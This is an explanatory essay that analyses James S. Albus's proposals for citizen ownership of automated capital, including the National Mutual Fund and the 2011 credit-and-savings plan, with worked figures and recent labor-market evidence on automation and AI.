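# James S. Albus's Path to a Better World and his later economic proposals

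## Albus and his earlier plan for a National Mutual Fund

James S. Albus (1935–2011) was an American robotics engineer who argued, from the 1970s until his death, that citizens should own the machines that replace their labor. In the economy he wanted, which he called Peoples' Capitalism, every citizen would draw an income from capital, meaning the machines, buildings and software that produce goods and services, and shares in the firms that own them. Albus worked out two plans for creating this economy. Under the first, a National Mutual Fund would borrow from the central bank, invest the money in private industry and pay every adult a share of its profit as a dividend. Under the second, citizens would borrow through local banks and buy into investment funds themselves, while a compulsory savings program held down prices. He published the second plan on a website and in a paper during the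 2000s, and then in a book that came out seven months after he died.

### Robots and the automated factory

Albus earned degrees in physics and electrical engineering, worked on satellite instruments at NASA, and in 1973 moved to the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. In *A Computational Theory of Mind*, an essay from the end of his career, he traced his work on robots back to his research on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. He had published a theory of the cerebellum in 1971, and in his doctoral thesis a year later he showed that his model could learn to control a robot arm.

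At the Bureau, he and several colleagues later developed the Real-time Control System, which splits a job into layers. A command to build a subassembly enters near the top. The next layer breaks it into fetching, mating and fastening parts, the layer below turns each step into reaches and grasps, and the lowest computes the movements of individual joints. Sensors provide feedback at every level, so the machine can adjust when a part is not in the expected position.

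During the 1980s this system coordinated the Automated Manufacturing Research Facility, an $80 million experimental factory that the Navy and the Bureau paid for. Engineers elsewhere adapted the same design to finish jet-engine turbine blades and to automate coal mines, and General Motors tested a machine-tool controller based on it at a plant in Flint, Michigan. When Albus predicted factories with hardly any workers, he was writing about a kind of machinery he had helped to build. Economics was a sideline that he pursued for thirty-six years.

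### The economic writings, 1975 to 2011

Albus first made the case for his plan in *The Economics of the Robot Revolution*, a science-fact essay in the April 1975 issue of the science fiction magazine *Analog*. He followed it in 1976 with a book, *Peoples' Capitalism: The Economics of the Robot Revolution*. Decades later, he still referred readers to the book for details and summarized the idea in two steps: raise the rate of investment through public funding and personal savings, then pay the returns on the public investments to everyone in equal shares.

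In July 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, held a workshop on robots. Participants came from Ford, General Electric, the robot maker Unimation and the auto workers' and machinists' unions. The office commissioned a background paper from Albus, *Industrial Robot Technology and Productivity Improvement*, and printed it in *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982). In the paper, Albus played down the near-term danger to jobs. He reasoned that each robot created two to four person-years of work somewhere in the economy, because it cost $30,000 to $80,000 by the time it was running.

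In the longer run, Albus wanted wider ownership of robots and automatic factories. He mentioned employee stock ownership plans, individual entrepreneurs who own robots, and "semi-public mutual fund ownership plans", which he cautiously said "might be developed in the future". This last option is about as close as he came to presenting the National Mutual Fund to this audience. He wrote more confidently that if everyone owned the equivalent of one or two robots, everyone would be financially independent, with or without a job.

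Albus described his plan again in 1983. In 1984, the artificial intelligence researcher Nils Nilsson summarized it, with figures, in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*. His summary is the source to use for the size of the fund and its bond program, but it is not evidence of what the 1976 book contained.

The remaining texts belong to a second period. Albus's Peoples' Capitalism website carried the full text of the 1976 book alongside a newer version of the plan, so it is easy to attribute the newer ideas to the older book. The newer version refers readers to *Capital Homesteading*, a 2004 book by Norman Kurland and colleagues, so it dates from 2004 or later. In December 2007, Albus published the paper *People's Capitalism: A Plan for Prosperity and Economic Justice* in the *Global Business and Economics Anthology*. He also wrote *Peoples' Capitalism: A Pathway to Abundance*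 for *h+ Magazine*, a publication for enthusiasts of human enhancement. The article was online by October 2010.

Albus's *Path to a Better World* (2011) came last. iUniverse published the 196-page paperback on November 22, 2011, after Albus's death on April 17. Less of the book is about economics than a reader might expect from its subtitle, *A Plan for Prosperity, Opportunity, and Economic Justice*. The chapters on free-market capitalism and Peoples' Capitalism take up 58 pages, and three chapters on science and technology, energy, and national defense take up 54. Albus called technology and energy "enablers". He considered cheap renewable power and intelligent machines part of the same program as the new financial institutions, because the dividends would have to come from the extra production.

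### How the fund would work

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would lend money to the National Mutual Fund (NMF), which would invest it in private industry. Firms would use the money to modernize their plants, and the fund would receive a share of any resulting profits. Every adult would be a shareholder in the fund and receive dividends from its profits.

Albus's plan differs from ordinary share ownership in two ways. People need no savings to take part, because the central bank's credit pays for the investments, and one national fund chooses those investments for everyone. The first feature closely resembles the proposals of Louis Kelso, the American lawyer who promoted employee stock ownership. The second makes the plan depend heavily on the fund's managers. A single body investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year would decide which firms and industries could expand, and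 a run of bad decisions would cut every adult's dividend at once.

Nilsson gave the target as about $300 billion a year, a doubling of the 1980 rate of investment in plant and equipment. With investment on that scale, construction workers and toolmakers receive and spend the money straight away, but the factories they are building may take years to produce goods. In the meantime, spending grows faster than supply and prices rise, which economists call demand-pull inflation.

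Albus's remedy was to require people to put part of their income into five-year savings bonds. Nilsson reported that the scheme was tied to indicators of inflation. Money held in bonds could not be spent on cars or refrigerators, so it would not push up their prices. The plan needed no new tax and took no shares from their present owners, but consumers would have to delay some of their spending so that the new factories could be built.

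### How slowly the dividends build up

The following example illustrates what the fund could pay, using round assumptions of a 5% annual return and 160 million adults. In its first year the fund invests $300 billion, or $1,875 per adult. A 5% return on that is $15 billion, or about $94 per adult.

The next year's investment adds another $94, and so on. If the fund pays out all its profits and goes on investing $300 billion of new credit every year, the dividend climbs in a straight line:

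| Years of investing | Fund's holdings | Yearly dividend per adult, before loan repayments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 trillion | $94 |
| 10 | $3 trillion | $940 |
| 20 | $6 trillion | $1,875 |
| 40 | $12 trillion | $3,750 |

The fund would take about 53 years to reach a dividend of $5,000 a year. Reinvesting the early profits would help only modestly. After ten years without any payout, the fund would own roughly $3.8 trillion instead of $3 trillion, enough for a dividend of about $1,180 instead of $940.

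The table also overstates the dividends, because the fund borrows everything it invests and must repay it. Suppose the Federal Reserve charged no interest and required repayment in equal installments over twenty years. Each installment would be 5% of the original loan, which is the same as the investment's annual return. The first year's $300 billion would then pay no dividend until year 21, and after forty years each adult would be collecting about $1,875 a year, half the figure in the table. Interest on the loans would reduce dividends further. If the investments earned 10% and the loans were interest-free, half the return would cover the installments and the other half could be paid as dividends from the start.

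So the plan depends heavily on how much new machinery earns. Based on the 1981 paper's figures, a fund investing $1,875 per adult per year would need 16 years to buy everyone one robot at the bottom of Albus's price range, and nearly 43 years at the top. An $80,000 robot earning 5% would then bring in only $4,000 a year. One or two robots would have to earn far more than that to make a person financially independent. An early robot that replaces a well-paid worker might well do so. But as competitors install the same machines, they cut their prices, and much of the gain passes from robot owners to consumers. People would still be better off, but more through cheaper products than through dividends.

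Faster growth would raise the dividend, and Albus counted on it. In his essay on his career, he envisioned average income rising by more than 5% every year. If the fund's yearly investment also grew by 5% a year from its initial $300 billion, the dividend after forty years would be about $11,300 per adult instead of $3,750, again before repayments. But other incomes growing at the same rate would be seven times as high by then, so the dividend would still be a supplement to them.

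This doesn't rule out a national fund, but in the NMF's first decade or two, $94 or $940 a year would not have replaced the wage of a worker who lost a job to robots. Albus seems to have understood that the process would be long. In the 1981 paper he expected robots to take about a decade to make a significant difference to productivity, and in the later plan he allowed three or four decades before every adult would draw a significant fraction of their income from capital.

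The bonds work on a much shorter timescale. If compulsory saving had to offset the new credit dollar for dollar, the average adult would put $1,875 into bonds in the first year, twenty times the first dividend. Savers would get that money back with interest after five years and could then spend it. In year six, when the first $300 billion of bonds fell due, the program would have to collect $600 billion to keep a net $300 billion out of consumer spending. The new factories are supposed to prevent this by producing enough by then to meet the extra demand. If the factories were late, or made things people did not want, the government would have to choose between requiring more saving and letting prices rise.

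### The reception Albus reported

Albus won prizes for his engineering, including the Joseph F. Engelberger Award for robotics in 1984. But he described the impact of his economic ideas as "slight" in his curriculum vitae, which NIST posted on its website.

Albus did not conclude from this that the plan was flawed. In his essay on his career, he wrote that an age of prosperity would need new political and economic institutions, and that these would be politically possible if people widely understood them. His 2011 book, *Path to a Better World*, was his last attempt to explain them. In a 2013 review, published twenty months after the book, the reviewer introduced him as an expert on robotics and intelligent systems.

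## Productivity, unemployment and the loss of wage income

According to the 2013 reviewer, the main contention of Albus's book is that as machines spread, there will eventually be too few jobs for everyone who needs an income. Albus makes this argument in a first chapter of about six pages. The chapter contains no statistics, so the argument depends on whether each step follows from the one before.

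### From steam engines to intelligent machines

Albus began with the Industrial Revolution, when engines replaced muscle power. Firms still needed people to control the machines and manage the business, so workers could often bargain collectively for fair pay. Albus credited this bargaining power with creating the middle class of the twentieth century.

Computers take over the job of control. Albus wrote that factories running mostly unattended were already technically feasible and were becoming practical to operate. Many also made their own essential components, just as machine tools make machine tools and engineers need computers to design computers. This matters to his argument more than he spelled out. He had calculated in 1981 that automation would create jobs in the robot industry if building a robot took many workers, but most of those jobs would disappear if robots built the robots.

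Albus concluded that capital would replace labor as the main factor of production. Firms would need a smaller share of the population to make everything they could sell, so unemployment would grow and wages would come under steady downward pressure. Most people would have little income besides wages, because only a tiny fraction of the population owned the means of production. Since workers are also customers, their lost wages would eventually reduce firms' sales and slow economic growth.

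This argument depends on two further assumptions that Albus did not state. Wages would fall generally only if machines became cheap and plentiful enough to take the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Total demand would fall only if the owners neither spent nor invested the money that workers lost.

### The two futures

Albus described two possible futures. In one, a small group continues to own most of the capital, and firms raise their profits by cutting jobs. High unemployment becomes normal, poverty spreads and growth slows for lack of customers. In the other, everyone owns some capital, so the profits of automation reach people who will spend them. Demand rises steadily, the economy grows quickly and the middle class recovers.

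A company with millions of small shareholders has as much reason to replace a worker with a cheaper robot as a company with one rich owner, so broad ownership would not prevent layoffs. It could support employment only if shareholders spent some of their dividends on goods and services that people still produced. Albus nevertheless promised low unemployment. That promise would be easier to keep in a society where nobody has to work, because someone who lives on dividends and isn't looking for a job does not count as unemployed.

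The choice between these futures also leaves out an alternative in which a government lets a few people own the machines, taxes their profits and pays everyone a basic income. A person with $1,000 to spend creates the same demand whether the money came from a dividend or from the Treasury. The argument about customers therefore supports spreading income widely but does not specifically support spreading ownership.

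### What Albus thought in 1983

Albus had been much less worried about jobs in 1983. Nilsson quoted him as arguing that productivity growth had not historically destroyed jobs and that work is never scarce. Albus thought the difficulty was distributing the wealth that robots created, as income, to the people who needed it.

Albus still thought so in 2011, but he now expected unemployment to grow unless ownership changed. The first chapter of *Path to a Better World* does not mention his earlier view. He was writing after the 2008 financial crisis, when US unemployment was around 9%, which may help explain the change.

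The two positions are partly compatible. In 1983 Albus was talking about the historical record, which was good because, as he later explained, industrial machines needed operators. We can learn little from that record about machines that don't need them. There may also always be work to do, such as teaching children and looking after old people, but it becomes a paid job only if someone has the money to pay for it. This reading fits well with what Albus wrote in 2011 about the workers needed to produce what firms can *sell*. If work goes undone because customers lack money, dividends would turn some of it into jobs.

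That works only if people do the extra teaching and caring. The 2011 book is about human-level artificial intelligence. If machines can do those jobs more cheaply too, extra spending buys more machine work, and having plenty of work to do doesn't help the unemployed. On this point Albus did retreat from his 1983 position.

### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of artificial intelligence research, was unconvinced by forecasts of mass unemployment, although he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, as he said in an interview with Staples (1983) in *Computer Intelligence*. He argued from comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specializing in the work at which they are *relatively* best. Even if robots are better than people at every task, their lead will be larger at some tasks than at others, so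 it makes economic sense to use robots where their lead is largest and people where it is smallest.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can make $40 worth of machine parts or pack 20 boxes, and a person can make $4 worth of parts or pack 10 boxes. While robots are scarce, a firm that moves one from machining to packing gives up $40 worth of parts for 20 boxes, or $2 a box. The firm would do better to pay a person to pack 10 boxes an hour, as long as the wage is less than $20 an hour.

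Now suppose manufacturers keep building robots until a firm can hire one for $6 an hour, just enough to cover the cost of building and running it. The robot then packs a box for 30 cents, and no firm will pay a person more than $3 an hour for the same work. The person still has a comparative advantage in packing and can get a job, but can't live on the pay.

Simon admitted that comparative advantage does not guarantee wages above subsistence. This concedes most of what Albus needed for his argument, because he was worried about income. It also means that whether a worker has low wages or no job depends partly on the law. If the minimum wage is above $3, the packer is unemployed.

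Nilsson thought artificial intelligence would drastically reduce the need for human labor, because machines could do both the old jobs and the new ones. In the packing example, firms would meet any increase in demand by adding another $6 robot. Nilsson welcomed this, as long as people had another source of income.

The labor economist Richard Freeman accepted Simon's principle but reached a conclusion close to Albus's. Freeman (2018) explained in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* that Simon had shown in 1965 that labor-saving technology raises wages in a well-functioning market economy. Freeman thought this suited the 1960s, when pay rose with productivity and machines mostly took over physically hard work on assembly lines. He expected later machines to become cheaper and increasingly close substitutes for people. A machine that is a near-perfect substitute for a worker pushes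 wages down, just as an additional worker would. Freeman's argument is stronger than Albus's because it does not require jobs to run out.

### The labor theory of value

Albus gave a theoretical reason why the present system could not cope with intelligent machines. He wrote that classical economics is based on the labor theory of value, which holds that the labor that goes into a good determines its exchange value.

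This is about half right as history. David Ricardo came close to holding the theory, but he made exceptions for goods that require a lot of machinery or take a long time to produce. Adam Smith confined it to primitive societies in which no one had yet accumulated capital or owned land. Most economists abandoned it after the 1870s. By 2011 the standard explanation was that wages depend on how much an additional worker adds to a firm's output, and economists can apply this to a world in which machines do most of the work.

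Taken strictly, the labor theory would even make Albus's plan unworkable. If only labor creates value, the products of a factory with no workers are worth next to nothing, and the factory makes no profit from which to pay dividends. Albus needed the simpler observation, which he made in the next sentence, that most people get their income from jobs. Ricardo's views on machinery would have been more useful to him. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* conceding that machines could harm workers while increasing the income of owners.

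### Jobs and pay in 2026

Research on industrial robots, the machines Albus knew best, gives his forecast some support. Freeman reviewed several studies of the period before 2018. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labor markets in the US and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues also found lower wages, but no clear effect on total employment, as firms kept their existing workers and hired fewer new ones. Graetz and Michaels studied 17 countries and found that robots were associated with higher wages and had no overall effect on employment, although low-skilled workers lost some hours.

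Fifteen years after the book appeared, the US does not have the high unemployment that Albus predicted for an economy with concentrated ownership. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and unemployment fell only because the labor force shrank even faster. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, attributed the shrinking labor force to lower immigration and an aging workforce, which mean that the economy needs hardly any new jobs to keep the rate steady. Some 28% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950. A low unemployment rate is weaker evidence against Albus than usual because the supply of workers is shrinking.

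The signs of trouble are clearer in office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer, mostly because firms hired fewer people rather than because they laid workers off.

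The researchers named AI only as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. Their figures on job advertisements are more direct evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021–2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. But those industries may also have hired most heavily during the boom.

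The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'* (Guastella, 2026) cited another Burning Glass analysis, which suggested that workers without college degrees may have their best job market in years. Albus had expected machines to replace factory workers, but any jobs lost to AI so far seem to be mainly those of young people starting out in offices.

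The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs* judged that AI's effect on total employment was probably small, though it may partly explain why new graduates struggle to find work. The data are too poor to settle the matter. Beech's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed out that federal surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and do not connect the answers to what happens to their workers.

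Albus's forecast about income has proved more accurate than his forecast about jobs. Workers' share of the value of output fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since official records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. In a speech covered by EconoTimes in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001. AI therefore cannot have started it, and the trend Albus predicted was already a decade old when he wrote.

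In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The labor share, which is hourly compensation divided by the value of output per hour, fell by 1.6% over the same year, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Hourly compensation, adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell, must therefore have grown by about 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5%, roughly a quarter of the gain in productivity.

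Wages did worse when measured against consumer prices. Average hourly earnings rose by 3% in the year to November, while inflation was near 4%. Albus described this kind of pressure on wages, but he expected it to come from a surge in productivity, which has not happened. At 2.1% a year, output per hour takes about 33 years to double.

### Whether customers would run out of money

Some economists have made claims similar to Albus's about demand. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues built a model in which smart machines can, under certain conditions, erode the customer base for what they produce, so that more supply eventually leads to less demand.

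Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) models how this might happen. In the model, AI increases the share of tasks that firms can automate, which shifts income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to capitalists, who spend less. Consumption falls, and firms expecting weak sales also invest less. Each firm automates to increase its own profits and ignores the resulting loss of demand for other firms' products. Output falls and unemployment rises, even though productivity has increased. This is very close to Albus's future of concentrated ownership.

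But in Fornaro and Wolf's model, this slump happens only if the government and the central bank do nothing. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same machines produce a boom. Investment rises first, and in the medium run workers consume more than before, because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share of it. Albus said that continuing with the existing system would lead to falling wages and slower growth, but in this model it need not, even though capitalists still own the capital.

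The central bank may not be able to maintain full employment alone. In the early phase, full employment requires real wages to fall, and because employers rarely cut nominal pay, prices have to rise. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment requires interest rates below zero, which the central bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor. They do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome. In late 2026, the US economy did not appear to be in one, with low unemployment and inflation near 4%.

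Broad ownership would help in such a slump, because the people losing wages would receive some of the profits. But dividends from a new fund, such as the National Mutual Fund, would take decades to replace much of a wage, whereas a government can cut payroll taxes within months. To protect demand, people would have to own the capital well before they lost their jobs to machines.

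## How the investment and savings programs would work

Most workers have too little savings to buy much capital while they still have a job, so Albus proposed in 2011 to lend them the money. Under his Personal Investment Program (PIP), citizens would borrow to buy into investment funds and repay the loans out of the profits. Under his Personal Savings Program (PSP), employers would withhold part of people's pay for five years to keep the new credit from pushing up prices. His book's opening chapter describes each program in one paragraph, without amounts or interest rates. The figures below, except those given as illustrations, come from the version of the plan on his Peoples' Capitalism website.

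### Buying capital on credit

The Federal Reserve issues credit to a local bank. The bank lends it to a citizen, who has to put it into an approved investment fund. Albus compared this to a 401(k), the American workplace retirement account in which employees choose from a list of funds. The fund invests in firms, which buy new machinery and pay the fund part of the resulting profit. This income repays the loan and provides the citizen's dividend.

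On the website, Albus proposed that the Federal Reserve lend through its discount window, where banks borrow when they are short of cash. Citizens would have 30 years to repay, with their shares as collateral, and would pay a yearly service fee of about 3% of what they still owed. The loans would come to about $6,000 a year for each person in the country, enough to double national investment. Albus pointed readers to Norman Kurland's work for one way of arranging this. In *The Federal Reserve Discount Window*, Kurland (1998) had proposed using the same facility for cheap loans to help workers and other citizens acquire shares.

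Suppose a citizen borrows $10,000 at 3% a year and uses all the fund's income to repay it. If the fund returns 7%, it pays $700 in the first year, of which $300 covers interest and $400 reduces the debt to $9,600. The next year's interest is $288, so the debt falls by $412, and so on. After about 19 years the citizen owns the investment outright and starts to collect $700 a year.

| Fund's yearly return | Yearly income from $10,000 | Years to clear the loan |
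|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | 12 |
| 7% | $700 | 19 |
| 5% | $500 | 31 |
| 4% | $400 | 47 |
| 2% | $200 | never |

If the fund returns 2%, its income does not cover the interest on the loan, so the debt keeps growing. The fund must return at least 5.1% to pay off the loan within 30 years.

Albus forecast on the website that by 2050 every adult would receive more than $50,000 a year from investments. His figure of $6,000 per person works out to about $8,000 per adult. The next table shows the yearly dividend after forty years of such loans, again at 3%, counting only the loans the citizen has fully repaid. It leaves out inflation because Albus expected stable prices.

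| Growth in the yearly loan | Dividend at a 7% return | Dividend at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11,800 | $21,600 |
| 6% a year | $22,400 | $51,000 |
| 8% a year | $28,200 | $69,900 |

Albus expected the economy to grow by 6% to 8% a year. If the loans grew that fast and the funds returned 10%, his dividend forecast would be about right. But US shares have returned around 7% a year after inflation over the long run, and at that rate the dividend would be roughly half what he promised.

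### When a fund fails

The book's opening chapter does not mention losses. On the website, Albus proposed insuring the loans against default and paying for the insurance with the 3% service fee. If a citizen defaulted, the bank would presumably take the citizen's shares and claim any shortfall from the insurer. Albus did not explain there whether the citizen would still owe the balance, or who would pay if claims exceeded the fees. If 10% of the outstanding debt went bad in a recession, claims could use up more than three years of fees.

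A fall in share prices would not by itself cause defaults, because citizens would repay out of profits and wouldn't have to sell their shares. The danger is that the firms could earn too little for a long period.

If citizens owe nothing after a default, they also have a reason to gamble. A fund with an even chance of doubling its money or losing everything earns nothing on average, but a citizen who invests a borrowed $10,000 in it either gains $10,000 or defaults and leaves the insurer with the loss. If citizens do owe the balance, a program meant to make them financially secure could leave those with few savings in debt. Strict approval of funds would reduce both dangers but give more power to whoever approves them.

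### Holding back pay

Under the PSP, employers would deduct money from pay to buy five-year bonds at market interest rates. Albus wanted high earners to save a larger share of their income, and a formula based on inflation indicators would reset the deductions every month.

Suppose three people earn $20,000, $60,000 and $200,000, and their withholding rates for a year are 1%, 5% and 10%. The program would withhold $200, $3,000 and $20,000. If inflation picked up and the formula raised the middle rate to 7%, the program would withhold $350 a month from the person earning $60,000 instead of $250. At 4% interest, it would repay that person's first $3,000 as about $3,650 after five years.

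Albus proposed withholding little from households that cannot spare the money. In this example, the lowest earner gives up less than $4 a week. But a family that already runs out of money before payday might have to borrow the $200, and at 20% credit card interest it would pay $40 a year to earn $8.

The graduated rates cause a different problem with high earners. Someone on $200,000 may already save $30,000 a year, and can put $20,000 of that into the bonds without spending any less. Suppose the three people cut their spending by 100%, 70% and 30% of the amounts withheld. The program then collects $23,200 from them but reduces their spending by only $8,300. It could reduce inflation more per dollar collected by taking more from the poor, which Albus rightly didn't want.

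The deductions might also have to be much larger than in this example. At the 2010 population, loans of $6,000 per person come to about $1.85 trillion a year, or 29% of all wages and salaries Americans earned that year. Albus did not propose to withhold a dollar for every dollar lent, and while unemployment was around 9%, extra spending would have put idle workers and factories to use. But the program would have had to withhold more pay as the economy approached the low unemployment he promised.

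Collecting the money would not be enough, because it must also stay unspent. If the Treasury sold the bonds and used the proceeds for roads or pensions, spending would only move from households to the government. On the website, Albus had suggested holding the savings in certificates of deposit or individual retirement accounts. Banks can lend out the money in certificates of deposit, and retirement accounts can buy shares. Savings in either form could finance investment, but then they could not also offset the new credit from the Federal Reserve.

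### When the bonds fall due

As with the bonds in the earlier plan, from the sixth year the government would be returning more money than it collects.

Suppose deductions match the $1.85 trillion of yearly credit and reduce spending by the full amount, and that savers spend whatever they get back. In the sixth year the government pays out $2.25 trillion and withholds another $1.85 trillion, so consumers have $0.4 trillion more to spend than they would without the program. Firms are still investing the $1.85 trillion of new credit, so total spending is $2.25 trillion a year higher, about 15% of US output in 2010.

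To meet this demand without inflation, output would have to grow by 15% in five years, or 2.8% a year. It would need to grow faster than that, since people also spend the wages that growth brings. Loan repayments would help a little, because profits paid back to the Federal Reserve are not spent on goods or services. Growth of 6% a year, the bottom of Albus's range, would raise output by 34% in five years, well above what is needed. Growth of 2% a year would raise it by only 10%. The formula would then have to increase deductions just as the first bonds matured, and savers would put much of their repayment straight into new bonds.

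### What changed from the National Mutual Fund

The 2011 plan replaces one large borrower with millions of small ones.

| | National Mutual Fund, as Nilsson described it in 1984 | *Path to a Better World*, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who borrows | The fund | Each citizen, through a local bank |
| Who chooses the investments | The fund's managers | The citizen, from approved funds |
| How people get a stake | Every adult is a shareholder | Citizens buy assets on credit |
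| What decides the dividend | The profits of the whole fund | The success of the citizen's own choices |
| How the state holds down spending | Compulsory five-year bonds, tied to inflation | Payroll deductions, reset monthly, for five-year bonds |

The new design prevents one set of managers from making a bad decision for the whole country, but citizens no longer share their risks. In the loan example, someone whose fund returns 7% finishes repaying 12 years before someone whose fund returns 5%, and collects $8,400 in dividends during those years, though neither may have known in advance which fund was better.

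The 2011 plan's payroll deductions are simple and quick to adjust, but they miss rent, dividends and other income from property. This would become a serious weakness if the plan worked, because as people came to live on dividends instead of wages, the PSP would have less and less pay to withhold, while consumers would have just as much to spend. Withholding from every kind of income would avoid this.

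Much of the plan stayed the same. In both versions, the central bank creates the credit, people can take part without savings, and current owners keep their property. Compulsory saving still holds down prices, and savers wait five years for their money. The doubling of investment that Nilsson reported in 1984 also appears on the website.

### Steering by the inflation rate

Albus argued on the website that withholding part of people's pay would control inflation faster and more powerfully than raising interest rates. He has a good case on speed, because higher interest rates can take a year or more to have their full effect, while a deduction reduces take-home pay on the next payday.

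Price data would arrive more slowly. The government publishes its consumer price index for March in mid-April, so a monthly formula could not respond until May, when spending might already be falling. On the website, Albus wanted to adjust the rate every two weeks, but the index comes out only once a month, so the monthly schedule in the book fits the data better.

A bigger difficulty is that prices can rise for reasons other than excess demand. If a war makes oil scarce, a household on $60,000 might pay $100 a month more for fuel. A simple formula based on inflation would then take another $100 a month from its pay. Albus intended the PSP to prevent demand-pull inflation, and he left room for judgment by calling for the "best available indicators". But no indicator cleanly separates excess demand from scarce supply. In the spring of 2008, oil prices were soaring, US inflation was near 4%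 and employers were cutting jobs. A formula based on inflation alone would have reduced workers' take-home pay further.

The Federal Reserve would also have less freedom to fight inflation. It normally does so by making credit more expensive, which discourages firms and households from borrowing. Albus wanted investment credit to remain available and interest rates to serve other purposes, such as managing the flow of investment between countries. Nearly all the reduction in spending would therefore have to come from consumers.

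### Whether the credit would buy new machines

Albus expected firms to use the investments to modernize their plants. But the approved investments he listed on the website included established mutual funds, which mostly buy existing shares from other investors. If a citizen's fund buys $10,000 of General Motors shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the seller rather than to General Motors.

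With $1.85 trillion a year, citizens could have bought about a tenth of all the listed shares in the US in 2010. Buying on that scale would drive up prices, and people who already owned shares would make the first large profits from the plan. If share prices rose by 40% and company profits stayed the same, the new owners' return would fall from 7% to 5%, and the $10,000 loan would take 31 years to repay instead of 19. The PSP would do little to prevent this, because its formula is meant to follow inflation, and the usual measures leave out share prices.

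Higher share prices help firms indirectly, since a firm can raise more money from each new share it issues. Lending citizens money only for newly issued shares that pay for new equipment would be more reliable. This rule would exclude most ordinary mutual funds. Kurland came close to proposing it in 1998, when he wanted citizens to gain their shares by financing growth.

Firms would also need enough worthwhile projects. They tend to choose the most profitable ones first, so the second trillion dollars will probably earn less than the first. A factory that returns 4% can cover a 3% loan, but its owner waits 47 years for a debt-free dividend. Albus argued that intelligent machines and cheap energy would keep creating profitable opportunities. That is plausible for a period of rapid automation, but the PSP would reduce those opportunities. A manufacturer is less likely to build a second appliance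 factory while the government is holding down spending on appliances, even if the manufacturer expects customers to get their money back in five years.

### Who approves the funds

The technology blog Next Big Future criticized the plan for risking the creation of inefficient state-supported enterprises. This could happen even though citizens choose their own funds. If a large carmaker went bankrupt after millions of voters had borrowed to buy funds that owned it, those voters would lose their collateral and the loan insurer would face many claims. Politicians would therefore have a strong reason to keep the failing company in business, perhaps by approving a fund that lends it more money.

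On the website, Albus proposed approving some investments by criteria like those investment bankers use and letting the lending banks approve others. He also cited the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement plan for federal employees, as a model. Most of its funds track broad market indexes, so officials have little opportunity to favor one company. This answers the criticism well, and it suits the 2011 plan better than it would have suited a single national fund. But index funds buy mainly existing shares. The approved funds that best resisted political pressure would therefore put the least money directly into new machines, while funds that financed new factories would need someone to decide which factories should get credit.

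## Economic justice through ownership

Albus put "economic justice" in the subtitle of his 2011 book, and its second chapter describes the society he had in mind. Everyone would own capital that paid enough dividends for a decent standard of living. Median income would grow as fast as the economy. Nobody would be poor or need to work, and there would be no limit on how rich a person could become.

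### A floor without a ceiling

The floor protects the poorest people, whom the condition about the median could leave no better off. Suppose five people earn $10,000, $30,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $240,000, and the economy then doubles in size. The condition about the median requires the middle person's income to rise to $100,000. Without the floor, the two poorest people's incomes could stay the same while the fourth person's rose to $140,000 and the richest person's to $520,000.

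The median condition also limits inequality more than "no ceiling" suggests. Everyone in the top half earns at least the median, so if the median is two-thirds of average income, roughly the ratio for US households, the top half must receive at least a third of all income. A handful of billionaires could then take at most the other two-thirds, as long as the median kept pace with the average, which it had not done in the US since the 1970s.

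### Jeffersonian Democracy

Albus called his system a blueprint for "Jeffersonian Democracy in a modern technological society". A copy of his website on the blog The Economic Realms defines the term to mean that voters should widely share ownership of the means of production. Thomas Jefferson thought that a farmer with his own land could vote and speak as he liked, because no employer controlled his livelihood. In 1776 he proposed that Virginia give fifty acres to adults who had less, though his ideal left out the people he enslaved. Albus wanted shares in automated industry to give citizens the same independence.

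The comparison between investors and Jefferson's farmers works well for employment, since a worker with a large enough dividend can quit. But a farmer decides what to plant and can eat the crop, while an investor depends on fund managers, customers and whoever approves the funds. Jefferson also feared debt as a threat to independence, and Albus's citizens would spend decades in debt. Their shares would be the collateral, so they would at least risk less than a farmer who mortgages his land.

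### Basic income and state ownership

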